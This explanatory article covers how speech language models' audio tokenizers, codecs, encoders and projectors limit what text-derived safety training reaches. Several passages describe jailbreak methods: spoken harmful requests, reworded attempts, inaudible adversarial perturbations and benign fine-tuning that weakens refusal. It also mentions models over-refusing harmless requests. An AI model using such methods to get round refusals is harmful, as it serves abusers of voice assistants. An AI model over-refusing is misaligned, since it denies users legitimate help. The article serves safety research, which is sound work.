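# How audio tokenizers, codecs and encoders limit what safety training can reach in speech-capable language models

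## What stands between a voice and a language model's refusal

A speech-capable language model takes spoken input and replies in text or speech. Research papers also call these systems speech large language models or large audio-language models, and voice assistants and accessibility tools run on them. Nearly all of them contain an ordinary language model, a neural network first trained to continue written text. This network, called the backbone, cannot take in sound, so developers connect it to other networks that convert sound into a form it can process. The backbone then generates the answer from the encoded audio. Everything between the waveform and the backbone is called the front end.

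Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In a speech system, this training can act only on the information that the audio front end passes to the model. Whether the system refuses a spoken request therefore depends on both the front end and the language model, which different teams often build at different times. Researchers disagree about which of the two decides the outcome.

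### From sound to answer

When a child asks a phone, "How many of these tablets can I take?" while a television plays in the next room, the microphone records changing air pressure as a long list of numbers, called the waveform. The waveform combines the words, the child's voice and the sound of the television. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such content into linguistic information (words and grammar), paralinguistic information (emotion, intonation and other vocal cues) and non-linguistic information, such as background noise. The child's age counts as paralinguistic information.

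Many encoders take a spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and records how much energy each slice has in each frequency band. A mel spectrogram spaces its bands roughly as human hearing does, finely at low pitches and coarsely at high ones. Some detail is lost before any neural network runs, because the spectrogram records the strength of each band but not the exact alignment of the waves within it.

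The encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, one for each time step. A common choice is the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. The information an encoder keeps depends on its training task. Training on transcription strongly encourages a network to keep the words but does little to make it keep the speaker's age, though traces of age may remain.

Some systems add a quantizer, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, and keeps only that entry's number. An encoder followed by a quantizer is a tokenizer, and its output is a sequence of discrete tokens. A projector then maps the result into the backbone's input space. For discrete tokens the projector is usually a lookup table, as Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, and for continuous vectors it is a small network. The backbone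 receives the projected vectors in the positions that written words would otherwise occupy, next to any typed instructions, and writes its answer piece by piece.

### Three designs

In the oldest design, a speech recogniser transcribes the child's question and a text model answers the transcript. The text model receives the same eight words whether a child or a pharmacist spoke them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes these cascades as inherently lossy, because the transcript drops every paralinguistic cue, and recognition errors carry over into the answer.

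In the second design, the encoder's continuous vectors go through the projector to the backbone without quantization. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, which appear often in safety research, work this way. The vectors can carry tone of voice and background sound to the backbone, though the backbone may not use that information.

Systems built on discrete tokens, such as SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, add codebook entries to the backbone's vocabulary. The backbone can then produce speech the same way it produces text, by predicting the next token. Discrete tokens lose acoustic detail, because two sounds that map to the same codebook entry are identical to every later part of the system.

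Some models combine these designs. Kimi-Audio feeds its backbone both discrete tokens and continuous Whisper features. DeSTA2.5, one of the models in Foo and Lee (2026), *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, combines encoder features with a written transcript. A model with one design can also behave like a model with another. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared Ultravox, a continuous-feature model, with a cascade that used the same backbone, and found that the two gave mostly the same answers, including the same mistakes, on tasks where a transcript is enough. A model's design limits what can reach the backbone, but it is less useful for predicting what the backbone then does.

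### Refusal, and why it comes from text

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to answer others with suitable care. It normally comes after the main training, when the model can already write. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other output. It gives high probability to openings like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the rest of the answer follows from there. Foo and Lee therefore measure a model's tendency to refuse by comparing its scores for refusal openings with its scores for openings such as "Sure" at the first position of the answer. They warn that a compliant first word does not guarantee a harmful answer.

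Most of this training happens on text, largely because developers build speech models from text models that already refuse harmful requests. They attach an audio front end, then freeze the backbone or adjust it only lightly so that it doesn't forget what it learned. Training on text and audio together from the start, as Google did with Gemini and OpenAI with GPT-4o, takes more data and computing power than most academic groups can obtain, according to Wang and colleagues.

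Harmful test requests also come from text. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took 246 harmful requests from four text collections and converted them to audio with a speech synthesiser. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) concludes that the three open models it studied refuse harmful speech because they inherited refusal from text, and that no audio safety data has reinforced it. This does not establish how companies train their closed voice products. *SARSteer* (2025) argues that effective alignment should make use of the dependence on text by taking its refusal signals from the text side, because the model's internal responses to speech are a poor source of them.

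A common measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Studies differ in how they decide which answers are harmful. In JALMBench, GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as a success for the attacker. Roh and colleagues use a classifier that returns only "harmful" or "harmless". The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. For one family of attacks, JALMBench tries 40 rewordings of each request and records a success if any of them works, which gives a higher rate than a single try would. A low rate can also mean that a model cannot follow speech and so gives few relevant answers, harmful or not. Peng and colleagues give this explanation for the low success rates of spoken attacks on SpeechGPT and Spirit LM.

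Word error rate measures how accurately a system transcribes speech. It is the number of words the transcript substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Because insertions count, it can exceed 100%. All errors count equally, so a low rate does not prove that the transcript kept the meaning. If a system hears "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn on the kitchen light", the rate is one in five, or 20%, the same as if it had misheard only "the".

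### What can happen to a feature

Audio can contain features such as words, the speaker's age, the sound of a television and a faint hiss. One of three things can happen to each feature between the audio input and the model's refusal.

The front end may remove information about how a speaker sounds before it reaches the language model, and then neither an attacker nor safety training can use it. For example, if a cascade drops tone of voice, the model cannot yield because a caller sounds authoritative or take extra care because a caller sounds like a child.

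A feature of speech may survive audio encoding, and safety training may cover it. The usual example is the wording of a clearly spoken harmful request, provided the language model backbone treats the words much like the same words in writing.

Or the feature may reach the backbone without being covered by training. It can then change the answer, but the model hasn't learned how the feature should affect a refusal. Most worries about speech models concern such features. Coverage is a matter of degree, and a single utterance usually contains features of all three kinds.

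Removal has an exact counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality. In words, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let S be the feature of interest, say whether the speaker is a child or an adult, let X be the waveform, and let Z be everything the backbone receives. If the front end computes Z from X alone, then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X)

where I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If children and adults are equally likely to call, at most one bit is at stake. If both would produce the same transcript, a cascade passes on none of that bit, and no amount of training on the backbone brings it back.

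Xie gives a short proof in *Lecture 4* of a course on information theory. Because Z comes from X, X and Z together hold exactly as much information about S as X does alone. That total also equals the information Z holds about S plus whatever X adds once Z is known. The added amount cannot be negative, so Z cannot hold more information about S than X does. When X adds nothing, the two hold the same amount, so a front end can discard a great deal without losing any information about S, and compression alone is not evidence that a safety cue has been lost.

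The inequality also assumes that the information has no other route to the backbone. If a typed instruction states that the user is nine years old, the backbone receives that information without the waveform. Removing the voice also leaves some clues to age, since children choose different words from adults.

This result sets an upper limit on the information the backbone could use, but it does not show that the backbone will use a feature that reaches it. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) distinguishes the information present in the projector's output from the part that a text-trained backbone can extract, and argues that such a backbone treats variation it never encountered in text as noise. In one of the paper's experiments, further training of the backbone alone made Ultravox far better at naming a speaker's emotion, so the projector's output already contained the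 emotional cue.

Processing can also make information easier to use without adding any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and under that definition the data processing inequality fails. For example, decrypting an intercepted message creates usable information, even though someone with unlimited computation could have recovered the content from the encrypted version. The abstract of *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* notes that cleaning or encoding a signal first cannot help an optimal classifier, but that practitioners commonly do so anyway. An encoder therefore cannot add information about the child that the waveform lacked, but it can put the existing information into a form the backbone can use.

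Mutual information has a further limit, which matters most for deliberate attacks: it is an average over the sounds a system ordinarily receives, while an attacker can choose one particular waveform. A tokenizer may ignore nearly all the hiss in everyday recordings and still change its output when an attacker adds hiss computed for that purpose. *StableToken* (2025) reports that even without an attacker, noise too faint to hear can drastically change the output of tokenizers designed to capture what someone said.

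### Three kinds of trouble and three rival answers

Papers on the safety of speech models tend to put rather different failures under one name.

The simplest case is a harmful request spoken in a clear voice. All three designs preserve the words, but a refusal learned from text may not occur when the same words arrive as sound. Attack success rate measures this directly.

The delivery or setting of a request can also change the right answer. A dose that suits an adult may hurt the child with the tablets. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, pairing speech that sounds harmful by itself with background audio that reveals a harmless situation, such as an emergency response or a game. A model that refuses these requests is over-refusing, which means rejecting a request that has a safe and helpful answer. Attack success rate cannot measure over-refusal because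 the requests are harmless. A cascade can get cases that depend on delivery or setting right only by luck or from hints in the wording.

An attacker can also alter the waveform with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the sound that is computed to make a model err and that a listener may barely notice, if at all. The model may mishear the request, which raises the word error rate, or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, which raises the attack success rate. One rate can rise without the other, because a badly garbled request often produces a useless, harmless answer.

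A front end that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a design trade-off in which discrete tokens risk discarding acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous features keep those cues but give an attacker more to exploit. Evidence about one problem may therefore not apply to the others, and the main competing accounts of where safety is decided rest on different kinds of evidence.

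Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens may be better than continuous features at preserving the safety a backbone learned from text. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, call the tokenizer the safety bottleneck and argue for defences both there and in the whole model. Roh and colleagues place the failure in the backbone. In their experiments, the backbone still detected harmful content after further training but stopped refusing it, while the encoder did not change.

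## Discrete tokenizers: speech units and neural codecs

Speech models use three main families of tokenizer. All three finally assign each short stretch of sound, called a frame, the number of the nearest codebook entry. They differ in how developers train the encoder and fill the codebook. That training largely determines which differences between sounds the numbers preserve.

### Units from clustering

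The oldest family of discrete tokenizers builds on self-supervised networks, which learn from recordings without transcripts. The network is usually HuBERT, which Meta released in 2021. HuBERT is trained to predict masked stretches of speech from the sound on either side. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of tokenizers, notes that this kind of training typically captures phonetic information (about speech sounds such as vowels and consonants).

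Developers then freeze the network, run many hours of speech through it, and sort the vectors from one of its layers with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The centres form the codebook. In a new recording, the frame at time t, with vector z_t, gets the token

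q_t = argmin_k ‖z_t − c_k‖²

which is the number k of the centre c_k at the smallest distance. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM read tokens of this kind, usually called HuBERT units. The procedure never tests whether the tokens are enough to rebuild the sound, so a system that has to speak needs a separately trained network to turn units into a waveform.

### Tokens trained on transcription

GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese and English voice chatbot from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses a tokenizer built from the speech recogniser Whisper. In *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) inserted two layers into the middle of Whisper's encoder. A pooling layer averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the number per second, and a quantizer replaces each average with the nearest of 16,384 codebook entries. They then trained the altered recogniser to transcribe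 speech. Its later layers receive only codebook entries, so it can transcribe well only if the tokens preserve the differences between words. CosyVoice, a speech synthesiser from Alibaba, used the same idea earlier.

Quantization preserves the words well. On the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the quantized version of Whisper had a word error rate of 2.10%, against 2.50% for the original. This does not show that quantization helps, because only the quantized version was fine-tuned, partly on LibriSpeech itself. On the harder part, the error rate rose from 4.53% to 4.90% despite the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning does not protect information about the speaker's age and mood in the same way.

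### Neural codecs and residual quantization

A neural codec is a tokenizer trained together with a decoder that rebuilds the waveform from the tokens. In Meta's EnCodec, as *EnCodecMAE* (2023) describes it, a convolutional network reduces 24,000 audio samples per second to 75 vectors of 128 numbers each. A quantizer turns these into tokens, and the decoder reverses the steps. Training penalises differences between the rebuilt sound and the original. It also uses discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish rebuilt audio from real audio, and penalises the codec when they succeed. Since the target is the whole sound, the codec is trained to preserve the child's voice and the television as well as the words. DAC, from the company Descript, and Mimi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, follow the same plan, though Mimi has one addition that concerns the words.

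One codebook of practical size is too coarse for this job. Codecs therefore use residual vector quantization (RVQ), which quantizes in stages, each stage coding the error that the stage before it left. For a vector z and M codebooks, with c_{m,k} as entry k of codebook m, the procedure given in *HARP* (2026) runs as follows:

r₁ = z

q_m = argmin_k ‖r_m − c_{m,k}‖

r_{m+1} = r_m − c_{m,q_m}

ẑ = c_{1,q₁} + c_{2,q₂} + … + c_{M,q_M}

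Here r_m is the residual that stage m encodes, q_m is the token it produces, and ẑ is the approximation that the decoder receives.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and each codebook has four entries. Codebook 1 holds (0, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, 1). Codebook 2 holds the smaller corrections (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25), (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The encoder outputs z = (2.7, 1.2).

| Stage | Vector to code | Nearest entry | Residual afterwards | Length of residual |
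|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.7, 1.2) | entry 2: (3, 1) | (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.2) | entry 3: (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.07 |

The tokens are 2 and 3, and the decoder receives their sum, (2.75, 1.25). If another speaker says the same vowel, the encoder might output (3.3, 0.7). The first token is again 2, but the residual is (0.3, −0.3), so the second token is 2 instead of 3. The two speakers differ only in the second token in this example, so a backbone that reads only the first codebook cannot distinguish them.

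In a real codec, eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each can express 1,024⁸ combinations while storing only 8,192 vectors. Early stages code whatever is large in the encoder's vector space, and later stages refine it. The features that are large in that space may not be the ones that matter most to a listener or for deciding whether to refuse a request.

### How many bits reach the backbone

A token from a codebook of K entries carries at most log₂ K bits. The bitrate of a tokenizer is therefore

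frame rate × number of codebooks × log₂ K

where the frame rate is the number of frames per second, in hertz. EnCodec at 75 Hz with six codebooks of 10 bits comes to 75 × 6 × 10 = 4,500 bits per second, or 4.5 kbps. That is a calculation and not a setting EnCodec was trained for: *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), the paper that introduced it, lists 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 kbps. Mimi runs at 12.5 Hz with codebooks of 2,048 entries, or 11 bits, and supports up to 32 of them, which gives 12.5 × 32 × 11 = 4,400 bits per second. GLM-4-Voice has one codebook of 16,384 entries, or 14 bits, and so needs only 12.5 × 14 = 175.

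Mimi is the most widely used codec among recent open speech models. Kyutai built it for Moshi, a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (Ballier, Saloev and colleagues, 2026) lists the voice agent Sesame and the speech translator Hibiki as other systems that use it. *Llama-Mimi* (2025) connects Mimi to a standard text-model architecture, and *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) uses it for conversation in Hindi.

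| Tokenizer | Family | Frame rate | Codebooks × bits | Bits per second | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units, Spirit LM version | clustering | 25 Hz | 1 × 9 | 225 | Spirit LM; SpeechGPT uses similar units |
| GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | transcription | 12.5 Hz | 1 × 14 | 175 | GLM-4-Voice |
| EnCodec | codec | 75 Hz | up to 32 × 10 | up to 24,000 | VALL-E, a speech synthesiser |
| Mimi | codec with distillation | 12.5 Hz | up to 32 × 11 | up to 4,400 | Moshi, Sesame, Hibiki, Llama-Mimi, Human-1 |

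These figures are upper limits, because some codebook entries may never be used. *SpeechTokenizer* (2023) reports that more than 600 of the 1,024 entries in EnCodec's first codebook went unused on a set of English speech, so each code carried fewer than 9 bits instead of the nominal 10. In *UMelCodec* (2026), a codec with one codebook used all 8,192 of its entries, but doubling the codebook left about 30% of the entries unused and slightly lowered the sound quality.

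At 175 bits per second, the lowest-bitrate tokenizer in the table can encode up to 525 bits in three seconds of speech. Recording whether the speaker is a child or an adult takes only one bit, but whether the tokens carry that information depends on training and has to be measured.

### What survives in the tokens

Mousavi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They froze each tokenizer, trained a small network on its tokens for each task, and averaged the results of three training runs. Their clustered tokens came from WavLM, a Microsoft network similar to HuBERT. They also decoded the tokens and used a speaker-recognition network to score how closely the rebuilt voice matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

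| Input | Word error rate | Emotion identified | Speaker identified | Voice similarity after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous WavLM features | 4.1% | 63.1% | 99.7% | not applicable |
| Clustered WavLM, 6 codebooks | 5.1% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 0.35 |
| SpeechTokenizer, 8 codebooks | 9.1% | 55.0% | 96.8% | 0.86 |
| Mimi, 8 codebooks | 9.7% | 51.1% | 79.5% | 0.70 |
| EnCodec, 8 codebooks | 8.4% | 44.7% | 94.3% | 0.72 |
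| DAC, 8 codebooks | 10.7% | 44.7% | 87.3% | 0.73 |

In word recognition, the clustered tokens do nearly as well as the continuous features, while the codec tokens lead to roughly twice as many errors. The codec tokens still contain the words, but in a form that is hard for a small network to use. When a strong recogniser was given audio decoded from EnCodec's eight codebooks, its word error rate was 2.78%, against 2.83% for the original recordings. A full-sized backbone may do better than the small network, but it also works from the tokens rather than the decoded audio.

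The emotion scores suggest that speech units keep more than the words. Clustered WavLM tokens match the continuous features, while EnCodec and DAC, which were trained to reproduce the whole sound, score 18 points lower. The words may account for some of the WavLM tokens' performance, since angry people tend to say angry things.

How much speaker identity the clustered tokens appear to preserve depends on the test. The decoder could barely rebuild a recognisable voice from them, but a network trained on the same tokens named the right speaker 92.3% of the time, and 76.6% with only two codebooks. Tokens can therefore retain information about the speaker even when the decoded voice is hard to recognise. Deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, without a list of known speakers to choose from, was much harder. The error rate was 13.5% with six codebooks, compared with 2.1% for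 continuous features.

Adding codebooks can even lower these scores. When Mimi went from 8 to 32 codebooks, voice similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.85, but the share of speakers identified fell from 79.5% to 63.9%, with large differences between training runs. Ballier and colleagues found that the first eight codebooks are identical in both versions, so the longer set cannot contain less information. The small network extracted less of it, which means that scores of this kind are lower limits on the information in the tokens.

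The network recognised background sound and music much less accurately from EnCodec tokens than from the continuous baseline. With eight codebooks, it identified 37.0% of everyday sounds in a test with 50 categories, against 92.9% for the baseline. For music genre, it reached 70.3% with two codebooks and 39.7% with 32, against 87.0%. These gaps overstate the information lost, because both test collections are small and Mousavi and colleagues found that RVQ tokens suffer more than continuous features when training data is scarce. They did not run these tests on clustered tokens, SpeechTokenizer or Mimi, the most common tokenizers in speech models, so the benchmark does not show how well a model using them could notice a television or a smoke alarm.

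In another experiment, the team trained a 357-million-parameter language model on each kind of token and tested how often it gave a higher probability to the better of two recordings, where chance is 50%. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, HuBERT units scored 60.9% and EnCodec 51.1%. On pairs where one recording kept the same speaker and the other switched, clustered WavLM tokens scored 86.5%, DAC 77% and EnCodec 65%. But on pairs that tested whether the emotion in the voice fitted the words, no tokenizer scored above 53%. The models could detect a change of speaker but showed little ability to connect tone of voice with words, which a model would need to do to make a safety decision about a distressed caller. These models were small and had no safety training, and larger ones may do better.

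The benchmark includes no tokenizer trained on transcription. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares one with Mimi on word accuracy and sound quality. Speech rebuilt from GLM-4-Voice's tokens had a word error rate of 8.43%, nearly the same as Mimi's 8.36% at six times the bitrate. GLM-4-Voice scored higher on an automatic rating of naturalness (3.39 to 2.89), but Mimi scored higher on a measure of likeness to the original recording (2.82 to 2.52). This pattern is consistent with the decoder supplying a plausible voice where the tokens don't specify the original one. These scores don't show how much information about the speaker's age or emotion the tokens contain, because a network trained on the tokens might recover what the decoder ignores, as happened with WavLM.

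### Distillation and the word "semantic"

A model that answers aloud needs tokens that are easy to relate to words and detailed enough to rebuild a voice. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi achieve both in a single codec through semantic distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Researchers use "semantic tokens" for the resulting first-codebook tokens, HuBERT units and tokens trained on transcription, and "acoustic tokens" for those trained to rebuild sound.

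*Moshi* (2024) describes the procedure for Mimi. During training, the same recording also goes through WavLM, and averaging reduces WavLM's 50 vectors per second to Mimi's 12.5. A loss term penalises the angle between each averaged vector and the output of Mimi's first quantizer. WavLM uses sound from both before and after each moment, and in a live conversation the later sound isn't available yet. Mimi can still run in real time because it needs WavLM only in training.

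This extra target made the first codebook better at separating speech sounds but lowered sound quality. In ordinary RVQ, all later stages can encode only what the first stage leaves over. Kyutai therefore split the quantizer into one codebook distilled from WavLM and a seven-stage RVQ that runs in parallel on the same encoder output. The decoder receives their sum, so the acoustic codebooks do not have to correct the semantic codebook's errors.

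The name "semantic" is an overstatement. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, tested several widely used tokenizers and found that they mainly capture phonetic structure rather than the meaning of words. Phonetic tokens group words that sound alike, such as "flower" and "flour", rather than words with similar meanings, such as "doctor" and "physician". *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) explains that "semantic" in Mimi refers to representations that should stay stable when the acoustics vary and that make the next token easier to predict. No tokenizer of this kind marks a request as dangerous, so the backbone has to learn that a certain sequence of speech sounds names a poison, and refuse on that basis.

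### Why semantic tokens still carry the voice

Several findings on Mimi and other codecs suggest that the semantic codebook holds more than speech sounds, and that a developer therefore couldn't remove the voice by passing only that codebook to the backbone.

*Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 codecs. For each recording, the team rebuilt the speech from the first codebook, then from the first two, and so on, and ran trained classifiers on every version. They counted how often a classifier gave the same answer as on the original recording, corrected for chance agreement, and wrote this as κ. The depth of a trait is the point in the stack of K codebooks where agreement first reaches 90% of its final value:

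depth = min { (k − 1)/(K − 1) : κ(k) ≥ 0.9 κ(K) }

Averaged over the codecs, depth was lowest for the speaker's sex and greatest for voice quality and age group. Laughter needed about 20% of the stack, and coughs and sneezes needed 50 to 60%. Moshi uses eight of Mimi's 32 codebooks, a depth of 7/31, or 23%. If Mimi resembled the average codec, eight codebooks would be enough for laughter but far too few for a cough.

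On average, the first codebook of distilled codecs preserved more of most traits than the first codebook of codecs without distillation, so imitating HuBERT or WavLM evidently does not remove information about the speaker. The comparison is loose because the two groups differ in other ways too. Depth is also relative to each codec's own best result, so a codec that keeps little of a trait can still have a shallow depth for it. The age test sorted adults into under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60, so it does not directly show whether a codec preserves the difference between a child and an adult.

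Distilled tokens retain speaker information partly because the tokenizer is trained to match features that contain it. WavLM's features identify speakers almost perfectly in the benchmark above, and the distillation loss favours reproducing that information along with the rest. Clustering can also preserve speaker information. When two speakers' versions of a vowel are far enough apart in feature space, k-means gives them separate centres, so the choice of token reveals something about who is speaking.

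Tokens can also carry prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Ballier and colleagues made 1,029 versions of "He arrived on time" by changing the last syllable in small steps, then tried to recover the settings from Mimi's eight codebooks. They recovered the duration in 92.3% of cases and the pitch in 15.5%. The pitch result is better than it looks, because there were about 40 possible values and a listener needs only a rough idea of pitch to hear a question. They point out that the duration result may be partly mechanical, because Mimi emits a token every 80 milliseconds and a longer syllable therefore fills more tokens. This would be true of any tokenizer with a fixed frame rate. Even if the tokens represented only speech sounds, a slow or halting speaker would still produce longer runs of tokens and more pauses.

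The semantic codebook also seems to encode intonation. Lee and colleagues cite *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), a study of the pitch patterns that end English phrases, as evidence that Mimi's first codebook contains information about those patterns. Everson and Ostendorf (2026) note in *Privacy-preserving Prosody Representation Learning* that the acoustic cues of prosody carry information about the speaker, so a tokenizer that preserves intonation probably preserves some information about who is speaking.

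Mimi's acoustic codebooks also carry some linguistic information. Ballier and colleagues overwrote the semantic tokens with arbitrary numbers, and the decoded speech still sounded much like the original. All eight codebooks together also predicted speech sounds more accurately than the semantic codebook alone. Safety training or filtering that uses only the semantic codebook could therefore miss words that the acoustic codebooks carry.

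Designers can partly separate words, emotion and speaker identity if they train for it. *Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) fine-tunes clustered tokens on several objectives. It scored far better on emotion than clustered WavLM, SpeechTokenizer and the single-codebook codec WavTokenizer. On words, it scored only slightly worse than clustered WavLM. Its tokens gave low accuracy in identifying speakers, but so did clustered WavLM and SpeechTokenizer, which had both done well on the same kind of task in tests by Mousavi and colleagues. The number of codebooks and the choice of classifier can probably explain much of the disagreement, but a claim that a tokenizer "removes the speaker" holds only for the test behind it. Everson and Ostendorf also trained a prosody encoder to suppress speaker information and found no harm to tasks that rely on prosody.

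Most developers of speech models do not retrain the tokenizer. Human-1 kept Mimi frozen because the codec already reconstructed Hindi well enough, and trained only the language model, which cut costs considerably. Reconstruction quality is a sensible test for a system that has to speak, but it does not show whether the tokens distinguish a child's voice from an adult's.

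## Continuous encoders and the projector

Many speech models skip the quantizer and send the encoder's vectors through a projector to the backbone. Most of these encoders are Whisper or derived from it, so the information that reaches the backbone depends heavily on what Whisper preserves.

### From spectrogram to vectors

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper converts a recording into a log-mel spectrogram. Software resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond window and computes the logarithm of the energy in each of 80 mel bands. The spectrogram therefore has 100 columns for each second of sound. Whisper large-v3, the version most speech models use, has 128 bands.

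Two convolutional layers then combine neighbouring columns, three at a time. The second layer moves two columns per step, so the 100 columns for each second of audio become 50 vectors. A stack of transformer layers, 32 in the large model, refines these vectors. In each layer, every vector can draw on all the others in the same 30-second window, so the vectors for the word "tablets" can also reflect a television that was audible four seconds earlier. Each output vector in the large model has 1,280 numbers.

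Preprocessing removes some of the sound before it reaches the encoder's first layer. A recording at 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, which cuts off the highest frequencies of an "s". *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the recording to one channel, which removes clues to the direction a sound came from. Each mel band merges neighbouring frequencies, and the spectrogram omits phase, which describes how the waves align. A child's voice differs from an adult's mainly in its higher pitch and in the resonances of a shorter vocal tract. Both affect which bands are strong, so most of the evidence about age should remain after this step.

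### What transcription training rewards

Radford and colleagues trained the encoder together with a text decoder on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. The decoder had to transcribe speech, translate it into English, identify the language, detect the absence of speech and mark times to the nearest 20 milliseconds. These tasks put strong pressure on the encoder to preserve information about words, language and timing. The transcripts also kept their punctuation, which put some pressure on the encoder to preserve the rising pitch of a question.

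This training neither rewards nor directly penalises keeping information about the speaker's age or mood. Early versions of Whisper tended to write plausible but nearly always wrong names for speakers, because many training transcripts included names. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names. This taught the model not to write the names, which is different from removing information about the voice from the encoder's output.

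Other work suggests that the encoder preserves a good deal of information besides the words. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the encoder's intermediate layers contain information about non-speech sounds, and *WhiSQA* (2025) uses Whisper's features to predict the quality of a recording. A projector that reads only the last layer, as in *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), may receive less of this information than the intermediate layers contain.

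Developers can also change what information the encoder has to keep. Goel and colleagues retrained Whisper large-v3 to produce captions that describe the speech, background sounds and music in a clip, which it can't do well if it discards background sounds such as a television. *OmniVinci* (2025) compared the resulting encoder, AF-Whisper, with the one from Qwen2-Audio and found it consistently better at understanding audio and speech. Alibaba trained a new encoder for Qwen3-Omni on 20 million hours of audio, but still mostly for transcription. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), 90% of the data was for speech recognition and 10% for audio understanding.

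The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) notes that the noise-removal software used to clean the training data also deleted environmental sounds and music, which could harm audio understanding. The team therefore chose at random between the original and the cleaned recording. It also froze the Whisper encoder for only about the first 20% of pre-training, then trained it with the rest of the model. Two systems that both list "Whisper large-v3" as their encoder may therefore have quite different encoder weights.

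### Projectors

The simplest projector is a single linear layer, which computes y = Wx + b for each encoder vector x. If the columns of W are linearly independent, which requires the output to be at least as wide as the input, x can be recovered exactly from y. A projector that does little more than change the width passes on nearly all the information in the encoder's output.

Qwen2.5-Omni is the usual example of a model with a continuous encoder and projector. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct its input path from Alibaba's report and released code. The encoder and projector turn the spectrogram into vectors with the same dimension as the backbone's text embeddings, and the backbone processes the audio vectors and text embeddings in one sequence. The length of the recording determines the number of audio vectors.

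Audio Flamingo 3 compresses more visibly. A pooling layer first halves the rate from 50 to 25 vectors per second, and adaptor layers then map each vector to the backbone's width. In two later models with the same family of encoder, described in *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), the adaptor is a two-layer perceptron:

y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

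The nonlinear function σ can map different vectors to nearly the same output. The adaptor's output is still wider than the encoder's 1,280 numbers, so any loss must come from the pooling, from a narrow middle layer if there is one, or from features the adaptor has learned to discard. A linear layer can also learn to discard features, so we can't tell how much a projector discards from its type alone. The type may still matter for safety, because Roh and colleagues found that the encoder and projector influence which property of harmless training audio weakens refusals most.

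DiVA, a voice assistant built on Llama 3, uses a fixed set of queries. Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, took the decoder that Whisper normally uses for writing transcripts and replaced its text input with learned query vectors. For query j and encoder vectors a₁, a₂, …, the central operation is

output_j = Σ_t α_{jt} V a_t

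The weights α_{jt} add up to 1 and depend on how well the query matches the sound at time t. Each query can gather information from the whole recording, but the number of outputs stays the same however much speech the recording contains. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni uses a similar design with 200 queries for every 30 seconds, or fewer than seven vectors per second.

Held and colleagues kept Llama 3 frozen and trained DiVA with two targets. The first is for the last N audio outputs to match the embeddings of the transcript's N text tokens. The remaining outputs can carry other information, such as cues about the speaker. The second target penalises any difference between Llama 3's internal state just before it answers the audio and its state just before it answers the transcript.

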